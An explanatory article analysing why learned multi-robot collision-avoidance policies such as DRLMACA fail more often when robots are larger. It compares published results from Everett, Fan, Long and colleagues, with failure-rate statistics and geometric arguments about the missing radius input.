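# Why learned collision-avoidance policies fail with larger robots and denser crowds

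## What a collision-avoidance policy does and how its failures are counted

A collision-avoidance policy is a rule for steering a robot to its goal without hitting people, walls or other robots. At each moment, it takes in what the robot observes and returns the robot's next speed and heading. Engineers can write the rule by hand, from geometry, or have a neural network learn it over a very large number of simulated crossings.

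Researchers usually model the problem on a flat floor and represent each agent as a disc. An agent is anything that moves and makes its own decisions, whether robot or pedestrian. Each agent has a goal position that the others do not know. No central controller directs the agents, and they do not exchange messages. In one common test, the agents start on a circle and each must reach the opposite point, so their straight-line routes all cross at the center. Another test uses random starting positions and goals.

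Each robot decides for itself how to move, even though a central server that knows every robot's position and goal can plan all the paths together and guarantee their safety (Fan, Long and colleagues, 2018, *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*). This is because the central computation becomes impractical as robots are added, the whole fleet depends on the server and its communication links, and the scheme does not work in an unknown building with people walking about.

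### The problem, and how a network learns to solve it

Everett, Chen and How (2021), in *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the task as an optimisation. Agent $i$ needs a policy $\pi$ that makes its expected time to goal, $t_g$, as short as possible while it keeps its distance from every other agent $j$:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[t_g] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \mathbf{p}_{i,t}-\mathbf{p}_{j,t} \rVert \ \ge\ r_i + r_j \quad \text{for all } j \ne i \text{ and all times } t$$

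Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the position of an agent's centre and $r$ is its radius. The centres of two discs of radius 0.2 m must stay at least 0.4 m apart, and this distance rises to 1 m for discs of radius 0.5 m. The agent must also end at its goal, and it can only move as its chosen speeds and headings allow. The time to goal is an expected value because an agent can observe a neighbour's position, velocity and radius, but not the neighbour's goal, preferred speed or policy.

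In *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Long, Fan and colleagues (2017) instead minimise the mean arrival time of a whole team of identical robots. Every robot has radius $R$, so the centres of any two must stay more than $2R$ apart.

Solving this exactly is hard, so both groups approximate a solution by reinforcement learning. A program runs the simulation repeatedly, gives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. Everett and colleagues give 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. An agent that comes within 0.2 m of another without touching it gets −0.1 + d/2, where d is the gap in metres, so the penalty shrinks from 0.1 at contact to zero at 0.2 m. All other steps earn zero. A discount favours early arrival by multiplying the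 value of the arrival reward by 0.97 for each step of delay, so arriving 20 steps later reduces it by almost half. Long and colleagues give 15 for arrival and −15 for a collision, and they also reward the robot at every step for getting closer to its goal.

The optimisation problem rules out collisions, whereas the reward only penalises them. A network that learns its actions directly from reward contains no check that the centres stay far enough apart. It reproduces behaviour that was highly rewarded in its training situations, and Everett and colleagues concede that learned methods typically offer no guarantee against collisions or deadlock.

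### A shared policy, or one robot in a crowd

The robots in a team can all run the same policy. Each robot has its own copy of the network and uses it to choose actions from its own observations, and only the training is shared. Fan and colleagues trained a policy this way with 20 robots moving at once, and later with 58, using the experience of all the robots to update one network. Each robot in such a team trains among others that swerve and yield much as it does.

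In the other arrangement, a single robot learns while the simulator moves the pedestrians by a fixed rule. *Compare a new policy to the baselines*, a guide to gym-collision-avoidance, the open-source simulator that Everett and colleagues released, recommends starting this way, with one learning agent and one that follows a hand-written avoidance rule. The robot adapts to that rule, but the rule doesn't change as the robot improves. Everett and colleagues' own training falls between the two arrangements. Their scenes hold 2 to 10 agents, some running the policy being trained, some heading for their goals without reacting to anyone, and some standing still.

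This affects how to interpret tests with larger robots. If a whole team shares a policy and every robot is made larger, each robot is in an unfamiliar situation, and so are the neighbours it relies on to yield. When one large robot drives through a crowd of ordinary pedestrians, only the robot has changed.

### What the policies observe, and the methods compared

A laser-based policy takes raw range-finder distances as input. Long and colleagues' robots each carry a scanner that measures 512 distances across the 180 degrees ahead, out to 4 m. The network receives the last three scans, 1,536 distances in all, along with the relative position of the goal and the robot's own velocity. Nearby walls and nearby robots both appear in the scans as short distances.

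An agent-level policy receives the position, velocity and radius of each neighbour as numbers. Everett and colleagues count nine numbers for the agent itself and five for each neighbour, so a scene with four agents takes 24. On a real robot, other software first has to pick the neighbours out of the sensor data and track them. Fan and colleagues object that this requires computation and makes the system fragile. A simulator provides the exact values directly, so comparisons between the two kinds of policy in simulation slightly favour the agent-level ones.

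Four methods recur in the experiments. One, Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), involves no learning. Each agent makes the smallest change to its desired velocity that avoids a collision, assuming that velocities then stay constant. Fan and colleagues use a variant, NH-ORCA, as their baseline; it is designed for wheeled robots that cannot move sideways.

*Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) introduced SA-CADRL, an agent-level method. It learns a value function, which estimates how long the trip to the goal will take from a given arrangement of agents. The version in the experiments takes at most three neighbours as input and checks for collisions by assuming that they keep their current velocity.

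Its successor, GA3C-CADRL, from Everett and colleagues, learns the policy directly, without that assumption. It takes in any number of neighbours through a recurrent network, which reads a list item by item and keeps a running summary.

Long and colleagues call their laser-based policy the RL policy, while Everett and colleagues call it DRLMACA. Fan and colleagues later combined this policy with hand-written controllers for open space and for close approaches, and named the result Hybrid-RL.

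### Ways to fail, and measures of crowding

A collision occurs when the centres of two agents come closer than the sum of their radii, or when an agent touches an obstacle. An agent is stuck if it has not collided but does not reach its goal within the time limit; some papers call this a timeout. A stuck robot may still be moving. Fan and colleagues saw robots with the laser-based policy wander near their goals, and attribute part of that policy's stuck rate to this wandering. The stuck rate also depends on the time limit, since more slow robots count as stuck when the limit is shorter.

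Deadlock is a stuck state in which agents block one another and none gives way, as when two robots meet in a corridor too narrow for both. Freezing needs only one robot, which stops or nearly stops because it rates every way forward as unsafe. Chen and colleagues attribute freezing to planners that predict where everyone will walk before looking for a path, because in a dense crowd the predicted paths cover so much of the floor that no route remains. A frozen robot may move again once the crowd thins, and the run counts as a success if the robot then arrives in time.

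There are two ways to express how crowded a floor is. Crowd density is the number of agents per square metre. Area coverage is the share of the floor that their bodies take up, $n \pi r^2 / A$ for $n$ discs of radius $r$ on a floor of area $A$. Density ignores the size of the robots, and coverage grows with the square of the radius. The floors and radii in two sets of experiments show how far the measures can part:

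| Experiment | Floor | Agents | Radius | Crowd density (per m²) | Area coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 8 × 8 m | 4 | 0.2 m | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| Everett and colleagues | 8 × 8 m | 4 | 0.5 m | 0.06 | 4.9% |
| Fan and colleagues | 7 × 7 m | 10 | 0.12 m | 0.20 | 0.9% |
| Fan and colleagues | 7 × 7 m | 10 | 0.36 m | 0.20 | 8.3% |
| Fan and colleagues | 7 × 7 m | 60 | 0.12 m | 1.22 | 5.5% |

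(The last row assumes that the robots in the density test have the radius used in training.) Ten large robots cover more of the floor than sixty small ones, at a sixth of the density. Coverage still understates how much space is lost, because a robot's centre has to stay out of a disc of radius $2r$ around each neighbour of equal size, and that disc has four times the area of the neighbour's body. With three neighbours of radius 0.5 m on the 64 m² floor, up to 15% of the floor is closed to the fourth robot's centre, compared with up to 2.4% for a radius of 0.2 m.

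Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it is tested on, so the same test can be a shift for one policy and not for another. Fan and colleagues trained their robots at a radius of 0.12 m, so a robot of radius 0.36 m has three times the radius of any robot in that policy's training. GA3C-CADRL trained on radii between 0.2 and 0.8 m, a range that includes the same robot. A test with forty agents would be a shift for GA3C-CADRL, which never trained with more than ten.

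### Failures per episode and per agent

An episode is one run of the simulation. It ends, according to gym-collision-avoidance's *Documentation*, when agents reach their goals, collide or run out of time. In their main comparisons, Everett and colleagues report the percentage of episodes in which an agent collided or got stuck. Fan and colleagues report the percentage of robots that did. The two percentages are not interchangeable, and the gap between them widens with the number of agents. If each of $n$ agents fails with probability $p$, independently of the rest, then the chance that an episode contains at least one failure is

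$$1-(1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is 1%, the formula gives a per-episode failure rate of 4% with 4 agents, 10% with 10 and 33% with 40, although the risk to each agent is unchanged. A per-episode failure rate that rises with the number of agents is therefore weak evidence that a policy handles larger groups badly, unless it rises faster than this formula implies.

Real failures are not independent. A collision involves two agents and a deadlock at least two, so failures cluster, which tends to make the per-episode failure rate lower than the formula gives. Everett and colleagues ran GA3C-CADRL ten times with 40 agents. Of the 400 trajectories, 4 ended in a collision and 1 agent got stuck, a failure rate of 1.25% per agent. If failures were independent, about 40% of such episodes would contain at least one. But if each collision accounts for two of the four trajectories, at most three of the ten runs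 contained a failure, and possibly only one did.

Ten runs is a small sample, and the larger samples also have limits. Everett and colleagues used 500 random test cases for each number of agents in their main comparison and 100 for each setting in their comparison by radius. They gave every policy the same cases, so no policy got easier ones than another. Small differences could still be due to chance, since a policy with no failures in 100 cases could have a true failure rate of around 3%.

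Collisions can also hide robots that would have gotten stuck. If the simulator stops the episode at the first collision, the results don't show whether the remaining agents would have reached their goals. The training loop of Everett and colleagues avoids this by letting the other agents continue, but an agent that collides after three seconds still cannot get stuck after twenty. A change that prevents collisions can therefore raise the stuck rate without making any robot more hesitant, because more robots last long enough to get stuck.

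In the published comparison by radius, the collision and stuck percentages always add up to the total failure percentage, so each failed episode counts as either a collision or stuck, not both. For DRLMACA with four robots of radius 0.5 m, 69% of episodes had a collision, so at most 31% could count as stuck. The share of robots involved in a collision was between 34.5%, if only two robots collided in each of those episodes, and 69%, if all four did.

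Everett and colleagues measure the extra time to goal, compared with a straight run at the preferred speed, and average it over successful cases only. A policy that fails in most of the difficult cases can look faster because its failures are left out of the average.

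## What happened when the robots were made larger

Everett and colleagues tested four collision-avoidance methods at two robot sizes, and only the laser-based policy DRLMACA did much worse with the larger robots. They put two or four robots on an 8 × 8 m floor with random starts and goals, and ran 100 cases at a radius of 0.2 m and 100 at 0.5 m. With four robots, DRLMACA's failure rate rose from 14% at the smaller radius to 71% at the larger, where almost all the failures were collisions. The failure rates of ORCA, SA-CADRL and GA3C-CADRL rose by at most five percentage points.

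Fan and colleagues, who created the laser-based policy, had earlier reported a much milder result. When they doubled the radius of robots running Hybrid-RL, their version with added hand-written controllers, only about 3% of the robots failed. The two results conflict less than they seem to, though part of the difference remains unexplained. The learned policies date from 2017 to 2021, so these results apply to that generation. ORCA dates from 2011.

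### Four methods at two radii

Within each case, all robots had the same radius and a preferred speed of 1 m/s. DRLMACA assumes that speed for every robot, so Everett and colleagues left it out of their larger comparison, where speeds vary.

The table gives the percentage of cases that failed, split into collisions and stuck robots. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the total, calculated from the published counts using Wilson's method, which works well when a count is close to zero.

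| Method | Robots | Failures at 0.2 m (collisions / stuck) | 95% interval | Failures at 0.5 m (collisions / stuck) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 2 | 4% (4 / 0) | 2–10% | 4% (4 / 0) | 2–10% |
| SA-CADRL | 2 | 0% (0 / 0) | 0–4% | 0% (0 / 0) | 0–4% |
| DRLMACA | 2 | 3% (0 / 3) | 1–8% | 23% (23 / 0) | 16–32% |
| GA3C-CADRL | 2 | 0% (0 / 0) | 0–4% | 0% (0 / 0) | 0–4% |
| ORCA | 4 | 7% (7 / 0) | 3–14% | 12% (9 / 3) | 7–20% |
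| SA-CADRL | 4 | 2% (0 / 2) | 1–7% | 2% (0 / 2) | 1–7% |
| DRLMACA | 4 | 14% (8 / 6) | 9–22% | 71% (69 / 2) | 61–79% |
| GA3C-CADRL | 4 | 0% (0 / 0) | 0–4% | 1% (1 / 0) | 0–5% |

DRLMACA's 69 collisions in 100 trials give a confidence interval of about 59 to 77%, so chance can't plausibly explain the rise from 8. ORCA's failures rose from 7 to 12, but two samples of 100 can easily differ by that much when nothing has changed, so these results don't show whether ORCA got worse. GA3C-CADRL's single collision is even weaker evidence of a change.

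The two-robot rows are more telling for DRLMACA, because two robots on an otherwise empty floor are about the simplest test of collision avoidance. With two small robots, it had no collisions in 100 cases, and its three failures were all stuck robots. With two large robots, it had 23 collisions, nearly a quarter of cases.

DRLMACA's stuck rate fell as the robots grew, from 3% to 0% with two robots and from 6% to 2% with four. The larger robots also collided more often, which left fewer cases that could count as stuck, so the lower rate isn't evidence that the policy was better at keeping them moving.

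### How much harder the task became

Larger robots have less room, so even a good policy would perform somewhat worse. Judging DRLMACA therefore requires knowing how much of its drop in performance comes from the harder task and how much from the policy.

One measure of difficulty is the extra time to goal in the successful cases. Everett and colleagues give the mean and the 75th and 90th percentiles, in seconds:

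| Method | 2 robots, 0.2 m | 2 robots, 0.5 m | 4 robots, 0.2 m | 4 robots, 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 0.18 / 0.39 / 0.82 | 0.43 / 1.11 / 1.65 | 0.40 / 0.62 / 2.40 | 0.95 / 1.22 / 1.86 |
| SA-CADRL | 0.20 / 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.27 / 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.26 / 0.38 / 0.75 | 0.48 / 1.03 / 1.71 |
| DRLMACA | 0.91 / 1.33 / 4.82 | 0.72 / 1.12 / 1.33 | 1.46 / 2.16 / 3.35 | 1.26 / 2.42 / 2.57 |
| GA3C-CADRL | 0.17 / 0.24 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.37 / 0.57 | 0.25 / 0.53 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 1.24 / 1.69 |

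When the robots were made larger, the mean extra time in the four-robot cases roughly doubled for the three methods that kept working. For GA3C-CADRL it rose from 0.25 to 0.60 seconds. That method succeeded in 100 cases before the change and 99 after, so the two averages cover almost the same trips. The task became harder, but robots could handle it by taking about a third of a second longer on trips that last several seconds.

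DRLMACA's mean fell instead, from 1.46 to 1.26 seconds. The first mean covers 86 successful cases and the second only 29, presumably those in which the robots hardly got in each other's way.

The robots also took up little of the floor. Two robots of radius 0.5 m cover 2.5% of it, and four cover 4.9%. In a separate demonstration, Everett and colleagues had six robots of the same radius run GA3C-CADRL to form one letter after another, with all their goals inside a 6 × 6 m region. Once parked, the robots cover 13% of that region. The researchers published no failure rate for this demonstration, so it shows only that robots of this size can manoeuvre in a much more crowded space than in the 100 test cases.

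The results for GA3C-CADRL and ORCA show that the task is solvable with larger robots, and that a policy with the right information and experience solves it. They don't show that learned policies in general cope with unfamiliar sizes, because GA3C-CADRL had already trained with a radius of 0.5 m, and ORCA isn't trained but puts the radius directly into a formula. DRLMACA trained with a single body size and is the only one of the four methods that receives no radius.

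### From two robots to four

DRLMACA's collision rate at 0.5 m rose from 23% to 69% when the number of robots went from two to four. A short calculation suggests that this increase does not reflect a separate failure to cope with crowds on top of the failure to cope with size.

Four robots form six pairs. Suppose each pair collides with probability 0.23, as in the two-robot cases, independently of the other pairs. The chance of at least one collision is then

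$$1-(1-0.23)^6 \approx 0.79$$

The observed rate, 69%, is a little lower. But the 23% is uncertain, and putting its interval of 16 to 32% through the formula gives a range of 65 to 90%, which includes the observed rate. The four-robot result is therefore about what would be expected if the policy handled each encounter as badly as it did with two robots and crowding had no additional effect.

The results for the small robots are consistent with the same pattern, though the data are limited. Eight collisions in 100 four-robot cases correspond to a collision rate of about 1.4% per pair of robots. At that rate, a set of 100 two-robot cases would have no collisions about a quarter of the time, so the observed zero is not surprising.

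This calculation is only a consistency check. Pairs that share a robot are not independent, since a robot that swerves around one neighbour may run into another, or may slow down and miss an encounter. The first effect raises the collision rate and the second lowers it, so they could cancel. Four starts and goals also have to be spread over the floor without overlapping, which changes the typical encounter. The calculation covers collisions but not stuck robots, and it extends only from two robots to four, which does not justify extrapolating to forty.

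### A comparison with robots that ignore each other

The table lacks one baseline that would help a great deal, namely how often the robots would have collided if none of them had reacted to the others. It is possible to estimate this roughly. Two random points in an 8 m square are on average 4.2 m apart. If two robots drive straight to their goals at 1 m/s and park there, then one of them, as seen from the other, travels about 6 m in total. They collide if that relative path passes within $r_i + r_j$ of the observer on either side, so the path sweeps out a strip of width $2(r_i + r_j)$. Dividing the area of the strip by the area of the floor gives the approximate chance of a collision. For a radius of 0.5 m it is

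$$\frac{2 \times 1.0 \times 6}{64} \approx 0.19$$

and for a radius of 0.2 m it is about 0.08. The six-pair formula extends both figures to four robots.

| Setting | Collisions if nobody reacts (estimate) | DRLMACA | GA3C-CADRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 robots, 0.2 m | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 robots, 0.2 m | 37% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 robots, 0.5 m | 19% | 23% | 0% |
| 4 robots, 0.5 m | 71% | 69% | 1% |

The estimate could easily be off by a third, so the close match at 0.5 m is partly luck. Routes between random points tend to cross the middle of the floor, which makes collisions more likely than the formula implies, and any rule in the simulator that favours long trips would do the same. But robots that stop short of their goals collide less.

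Even so, DRLMACA avoided most of the collisions that would have happened without avoidance when the radius was 0.2 m, but it seems to have avoided few of them at 0.5 m, where GA3C-CADRL avoided nearly all. Enlarging the robots multiplies the number of dangerous encounters by about 2.5, in proportion to the radius. If DRLMACA had kept its success rate per encounter, its collisions would have risen by roughly that factor, from 8% to about 19% with four robots. The harder task does not explain the remaining 50 percentage points.

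A direct measurement would be better than this estimate and easy to make. The simulator of Everett and colleagues already includes agents that head for their goals without reacting to other agents, so two or four of them could be run through the same 100 cases.

### The radius sweep

The first evidence on other body sizes came from demonstrations. Long and colleagues trained their policy on discs of one radius, then showed it steering a mixed team of robots to their goals without a collision. Only two robots in that team had the training shape and size. Fan and colleagues showed a similar run with ten mixed robots, and another with physical robots that were square and twice the size of the simulated discs. A single successful run is weak evidence about a failure rate. Fan and colleagues also describe the simulated robots in their mixed team as different from the training discs in shape but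 similar in size, which is why they went on to test size separately.

The test used ten robots on a 7 × 7 m floor, all with a radius of 0.12, 0.18, 0.24, 0.30 or 0.36 m. The first is the training radius and the last is three times as large. The number of robots stayed the same, so crowd density stayed at 0.2 robots per square metre, well below the average of about 0.8 that Fan and colleagues give for training. An unfamiliar number of neighbours therefore did not cause any failures that appeared as the radius grew.

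At twice the training radius, about 3% of the Hybrid-RL robots failed. At larger sizes, Hybrid-RL's collision rate rose but stayed well below that of the plain RL policy, which Everett and colleagues call DRLMACA. The text doesn't include either rate. The accompanying plot does little to distinguish the methods, because its caption names the RL policy and NH-ORCA while the text discusses Hybrid-RL and the RL policy. These details come from the 2018 manuscript; the journal version is *Distributed multi-robot collision avoidance via deep reinforcement learning for navigation* (2020).

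Ten robots and 50 repeats give 500 trips, so a 3% failure rate means about 15 robots failed. The 95% interval would be 2 to 5% if the trips were independent, but they were not, because collisions stop robots in pairs. Fan and colleagues also seem to have used one scenario per radius, and 50 runs of a single layout would provide less information than runs of 50 different layouts.

Fan and colleagues conclude that Hybrid-RL has learned to keep an appropriate safety margin, and they also credit a hand-set safety distance in the controller. The learned margin probably doesn't explain why Hybrid-RL did better than the plain policy, because both use the same trained network. The difference must come from the hand-written parts of Hybrid-RL, which take over when an obstacle is very close.

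### Why 3% and 69% can both be right

Part of the gap comes from how failures are counted. Fan and colleagues count robots that failed, whereas Everett and colleagues count cases in which anything went wrong. If the 15 failed Hybrid-RL robots were all in different runs, 30% of the 50 runs contained a failure. If they failed in pairs, about 8 runs did, or roughly 15%. So by the stricter measure of counting cases, Hybrid-RL failed in something like 15 to 30% of runs with ten robots at twice the training radius.

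The two ways of counting do not explain the gap, because they agree in a two-robot case, where a collision involves both robots. With one other robot to avoid, 23% of the DRLMACA robots collided, while 3% of the Hybrid-RL robots failed with nine others to avoid. Crowding cannot explain the gap either, because the ten Hybrid-RL robots, each with a radius of 0.24 m, covered 3.7% of their floor, more than the 2.5% that the two large robots covered.

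The amount of enlargement is a more likely explanation for the apparent contradiction. A radius of 0.5 m is about 4.2 times 0.12 m, far outside the range that Fan and colleagues tested. On that reading the results are consistent, because the policy still worked when the radius doubled, got worse as it approached triple, and had broken down by the time it quadrupled.

But the policy in the comparison probably never trained at 0.12 m. Everett and colleagues used an independent reimplementation, Tianyu Liu's *rl-collision-avoidance* (2018), rather than the original software. In the copy of the code now online, the training robots are rectangles of 0.44 × 0.38 m rather than discs, and a comment in the file attributes these dimensions to a robot manufacturer's website. Half the length is 0.22 m and half the width is 0.19 m, so a disc of radius 0.2 m is close to the training size. A disc of radius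 0.5 m is 2.3 to 2.6 times as large, or 1.7 times if the rectangle is measured from its center to its corners.

The table shows how this affects the comparison. The contact distance is the distance between two robots' centres when their bodies touch. For rectangular robots, the figure is for two that meet squarely.

| Test | Contact distance in training | Contact distance in the test | Ratio | Increase |
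|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, radius 0.24 m | 0.24 m | 0.48 m | 2.0 | 0.24 m |
| Fan and colleagues, radius 0.36 m | 0.24 m | 0.72 m | 3.0 | 0.48 m |
| Everett and colleagues, radius 0.5 m, if the policy trained on discs of 0.12 m | 0.24 m | 1.00 m | 4.2 | 0.76 m |
| Everett and colleagues, radius 0.5 m, if the policy trained on the rectangles | 0.38–0.44 m | 1.00 m | 2.3–2.6 | 0.56–0.62 m |

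If the policy was trained on the rectangles, the ratio falls inside the range of the sweep, and size relative to training no longer explains why one policy did so much worse. The absolute increase in metres might still explain it. A robot that has learned to pass others at a certain distance keeps that distance whatever its size, and half a metre of extra contact distance uses up more of it than a quarter of a metre does. The large robots of Everett and colleagues add more contact distance than the largest robots in the sweep, whichever training size is correct, except when rectangles meet near their corners.

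The policies also differ, since the 3% is for Hybrid-RL and the 69% is for a version of the plain policy without its protective controllers. Fan and colleagues report that the plain policy collided clearly more often with larger robots, but the published text doesn't give its figure at twice the radius, the one number that would allow a fair comparison.

### How far to trust the 69%

Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their version of DRLMACA did worse than its creators had reported, which is the main weakness of their result. It did worse even before the robots were made larger. In the tests by Long and colleagues, all robots reached their goals when 4 to 15 of them crossed a circle, and the success rate first dropped with 20 robots, to 96.5%. In the comparison by radius, DRLMACA failed in 14% of cases with just four robots of 0.2 m radius, at less than a third of the crowd density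 of those circle tests. Between 5.5 and 14% of the individual robots failed, whereas none failed in the four-robot tests by Long and colleagues.

Everett and colleagues write that the reimplementation uses the same hyperparameters, training scheme, network architecture and reward function as the paper. The online copy of *rl-collision-avoidance* matches the paper in many respects, including the three layers of 512 laser distances and the rewards of 15 and −15, but it departs from it in others:

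- The laser reaches 6 m, compared with 4 m in the paper.
- The instructions call for 24 robots in the first stage of training and 44 in the second, where the paper has 20 and 58.
- A robot has arrived when it comes within 0.5 m of its goal, compared with 0.1 m.
- Training runs on a grid with a resolution of 0.2 m, half the length of a robot, so the simulated bodies are only approximately the size that the file specifies.

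Everett and colleagues consulted the code in September 2019, and it may have changed since then. They say only that they ran a trained DRLMACA policy. The repository includes trained networks for both stages, but they do not say whether they used one of these or trained their own.

Moving the policy to another simulator could also introduce errors. The code divides every laser distance by 6 m and subtracts 0.5 before passing it to the network. If the new simulator scaled distances differently, every obstacle would appear nearer or farther than it is. There is no evidence that this happened, but such a mistake would make the policy perform somewhat worse than the published one.

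A faulty copy of the policy could explain the whole effect only if the fault mattered mainly for large robots. A fault that hurt the policy equally at every size would raise the failure rate at both radii, but it would not take the two-robot collision count from 0 to 23. The copy might, for example, pass other robots more closely than the original does, which would cause collisions between large robots but not small ones. In that case, the original policy would break down at a larger radius or less abruptly.

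The comparison also comes from the inventors of a rival method. GA3C-CADRL and SA-CADRL are their own, so they had every reason to get the best out of them and less reason to spend weeks repairing someone else's policy. They tested at a radius that their own training had covered and the other policy's had not. None of this is improper, and they disclosed the discrepancy, but the table probably favors their methods. The sweep by Fan and colleagues has the opposite bias, because they wanted to show that their policy is robust.

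Both groups found that the plain laser-based policy collides more as robots get larger than the size it was trained on, even though one group had an interest in finding the opposite. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but how much collisions increase is uncertain. The 69% is best taken as the result for one reimplementation at one radius.

Both experiments enlarged every robot at once, so the cause of the failures is unclear. A robot may fail because its own body is too large for the gaps its policy leaves, or because its neighbours look unfamiliar in the laser scans and no longer yield as they did in training. Testing one large robot among small ones, and one small robot among large ones, would help distinguish these causes. The mixed teams in the demonstrations included such combinations, but without failure rates there is no way to tell which robot was at fault when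 a large one and a small one met.

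## Why a policy may not know its own size

The laser-based policy has no input for the radius of the robot it steers. This made no difference in training, because every robot had the same radius. On a larger robot, the policy still responds to each laser reading as if the robot were the original size, so it steers too close to obstacles. Larger neighbours cause less trouble because their surfaces show up in the scan. Most of the extra collisions in the tests with larger robots therefore probably come from the robot's own size rather than its neighbours' unfamiliar appearance.

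### The inputs

At each step, Fan and colleagues' network receives the 1,536 laser distances and four other numbers: the distance and direction of the goal, and the robot's forward speed and turning rate. Only the simulator uses the robot's radius, to decide when to give the collision penalty. The network learns from these penalties which readings tend to precede a collision, so its response to a short reading is built around the 0.12 m radius and suits only a robot of that size.

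Training could not have exposed the missing radius, because a number that never changes doesn't help the policy choose between actions. But a robot of radius 0.12 m and one of radius 0.5 m give the network identical inputs if they have the same position, goal, speed and surroundings, and a scanner at the centre of the body. The network therefore returns the same distribution over speeds and turning rates for both, even if the smaller robot has plenty of room and the larger one is about to hit something.

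### Free space that isn't there

Let $D$ be the distance between the centres of two robots, $r$ the radius of the robot doing the measuring and $r_j$ the radius of its neighbour. A scanner at the robot's centre measures the distance to the neighbour's surface, which at the nearest point is $z = D - r_j$. The gap between the two bodies is then

$$g = D - r_j - r = z - r$$

The last expression includes the robot's own radius but not the neighbour's, because the reading already accounts for the neighbour's. The same formula holds for a wall.

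When the bodies touch, the gap is zero and the reading equals the robot's own radius. This is also true of an earlier laser-based policy, described in *Deep-Learned Collision Avoidance Policy for Distributed Multi-Agent Navigation* (Long, Liu and Pan, 2016). Each agent has a simulated scanner at its centre, with distances that run from the agent's radius up to 4 m.

A policy trained on a robot of radius 0.12 m treats a reading of 0.5 m as 0.38 m of free space, but a robot of radius 0.5 m is already touching the obstacle at that reading. The policy overestimates the larger robot's free space by 0.38 m at every distance, which is large compared with ordinary sensor noise. The laser on Fan and colleagues' physical robots, for example, is accurate to about 3 cm within a metre. Any evasive move the policy learned to make only at readings below 0.5 m comes too late for the larger robot.

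The lost reaction time is fairly small. Two robots that approach head-on at 1 m/s each cover 0.38 m in 0.19 seconds, or about two decisions at the policy's rate of ten per second. The more serious problem is how widely they pass. Suppose the trained policy leaves a gap $m$ beside other robots, so that it keeps their surfaces at least $0.12 + m$ from its scanner. If the neighbour has a radius of 0.5 m, the two centres pass at a distance of

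$$0.12 + m + 0.5 = 0.62 + m$$

Two robots with a radius of 0.5 m need 1.0 m between their centres, so they collide unless the gap $m$ is at least 0.38 m. At a radius of 0.2 m, $m$ only has to be 0.08 m. A policy that habitually leaves a gap of 0.2 m would avoid collisions at the smaller size, but at the larger size the robot would swerve and still hit its neighbour.

This fits the collision rate that Everett and colleagues measured for DRLMACA with large robots, which is close to what simple geometry predicts for robots that do not react to each other. The policy may have reacted as usual, but by too little. A single fixed gap is a simplification, because real policies pass at varying distances and a robot can sometimes avoid a collision by stopping to wait when swerving would not have been enough.

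The unseen part of the radius is also a better basis for comparing the two size experiments than the total increase in contact distance. Half of that increase comes from the neighbour's larger radius, which appears in the scan. Only the half from the robot's own radius reduces the learned gap.

| Test | Own radius in training | Own radius in the test | Gap the policy must already leave |
|---|---|---|---|
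| Fan and colleagues, twice the training size | 0.12 m | 0.24 m | 0.12 m |
| Fan and colleagues, three times the training size | 0.12 m | 0.36 m | 0.24 m |
| Everett and colleagues, small robots, if the policy trained on discs of 0.12 m | 0.12 m | 0.2 m | 0.08 m |
| Everett and colleagues, small robots, if it trained on rectangles | 0.19–0.22 m | 0.2 m | about 0 |
| Everett and colleagues, large robots, if it trained on discs of 0.12 m | 0.12 m | 0.5 m | 0.38 m |
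| Everett and colleagues, large robots, if it trained on rectangles | 0.19–0.22 m | 0.5 m | 0.28–0.31 m |

(For the rectangles, the training radius is half the width or half the length. Measured to the corners, it is 0.29 m and the last figure falls to 0.21 m.)

Under either assumption about the robot size used in training, Everett and colleagues' small robots needed almost no spare gap, and their large robots needed more than any robot in Fan and colleagues' sweep, not counting contacts near the corners. The uncertainty about the reimplementation's training size therefore affects the numbers but does not change the explanation.

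The gap that a learned policy leaves between agents depends on the scene. Long, Liu and Pan measured the smallest gap that their policy left in each of six scenarios, with agents of radius 0.2 m. The gap was 28 cm when agents crossed a circle, 17 cm with random starts and goals, 3 cm when two groups crossed and 1 cm among three obstacles. They note that the policy leaves less clearance in clutter than in the open. If all the agents had grown equally and kept their paths, each radius could have increased by 14 cm in the circle before two agents touched, but by no more than about 1 cm among the obstacles.

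Gaps that vary this much would make collisions rise gradually with body size, starting in the tightest encounters. Fan and colleagues describe this pattern in their sweep. But the gap measurements come from a different network, which learned by copying ORCA's choices in about 310,000 simulated examples, and its program also picks the safest of several candidate velocities before the agent moves, so we can't tell from them how much room DRLMACA leaves.

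### Where the scanner sits

Fan and colleagues write that in practice they mount the scanner at the front of the robot, where less of the view is blocked. A scanner mounted a distance $a$ ahead of the robot's centre reads $r - a$ at the moment of a head-on contact. On the front rim, $a$ equals $r$, so the reading is zero whatever the robot's size. A scanner there measures the free space straight ahead directly, which removes the error in that direction.

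The error remains at the sides of the robot. If the near edge of an obstacle lies 0.3 m to the left of the scanner's path, a robot of radius 0.12 m that drives straight on clears it by 0.18 m, but a robot of radius 0.5 m hits it with its left side. Both robots get the same readings as they approach.

The scanner also covers only the 180 degrees ahead, so an obstacle drops out of view before the robot has finished passing it. With a central scanner, a post beside the robot's path leaves the view once it is level with the robot's centre. The two older scans in the network's input still show it for another 0.2 seconds, in which a robot at 1 m/s travels 0.2 m. A body of radius 0.12 m clears the post in that distance, but one of radius 0.5 m still has 0.3 m to go. If the network then turns the robot back toward its goal, the robot's side can hit the post. With the scanner on the front rim, the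 larger body still has 0.8 m to go when the post disappears from the input.

Neither Fan and colleagues nor Everett and colleagues say where the scanner sat in simulation. The remark by Fan and colleagues refers to a photograph of their physical robots. So the 0.38 m figure holds in every direction if the scanner was at the centre in both training and testing, but only toward the sides if it was on the front rim in both.

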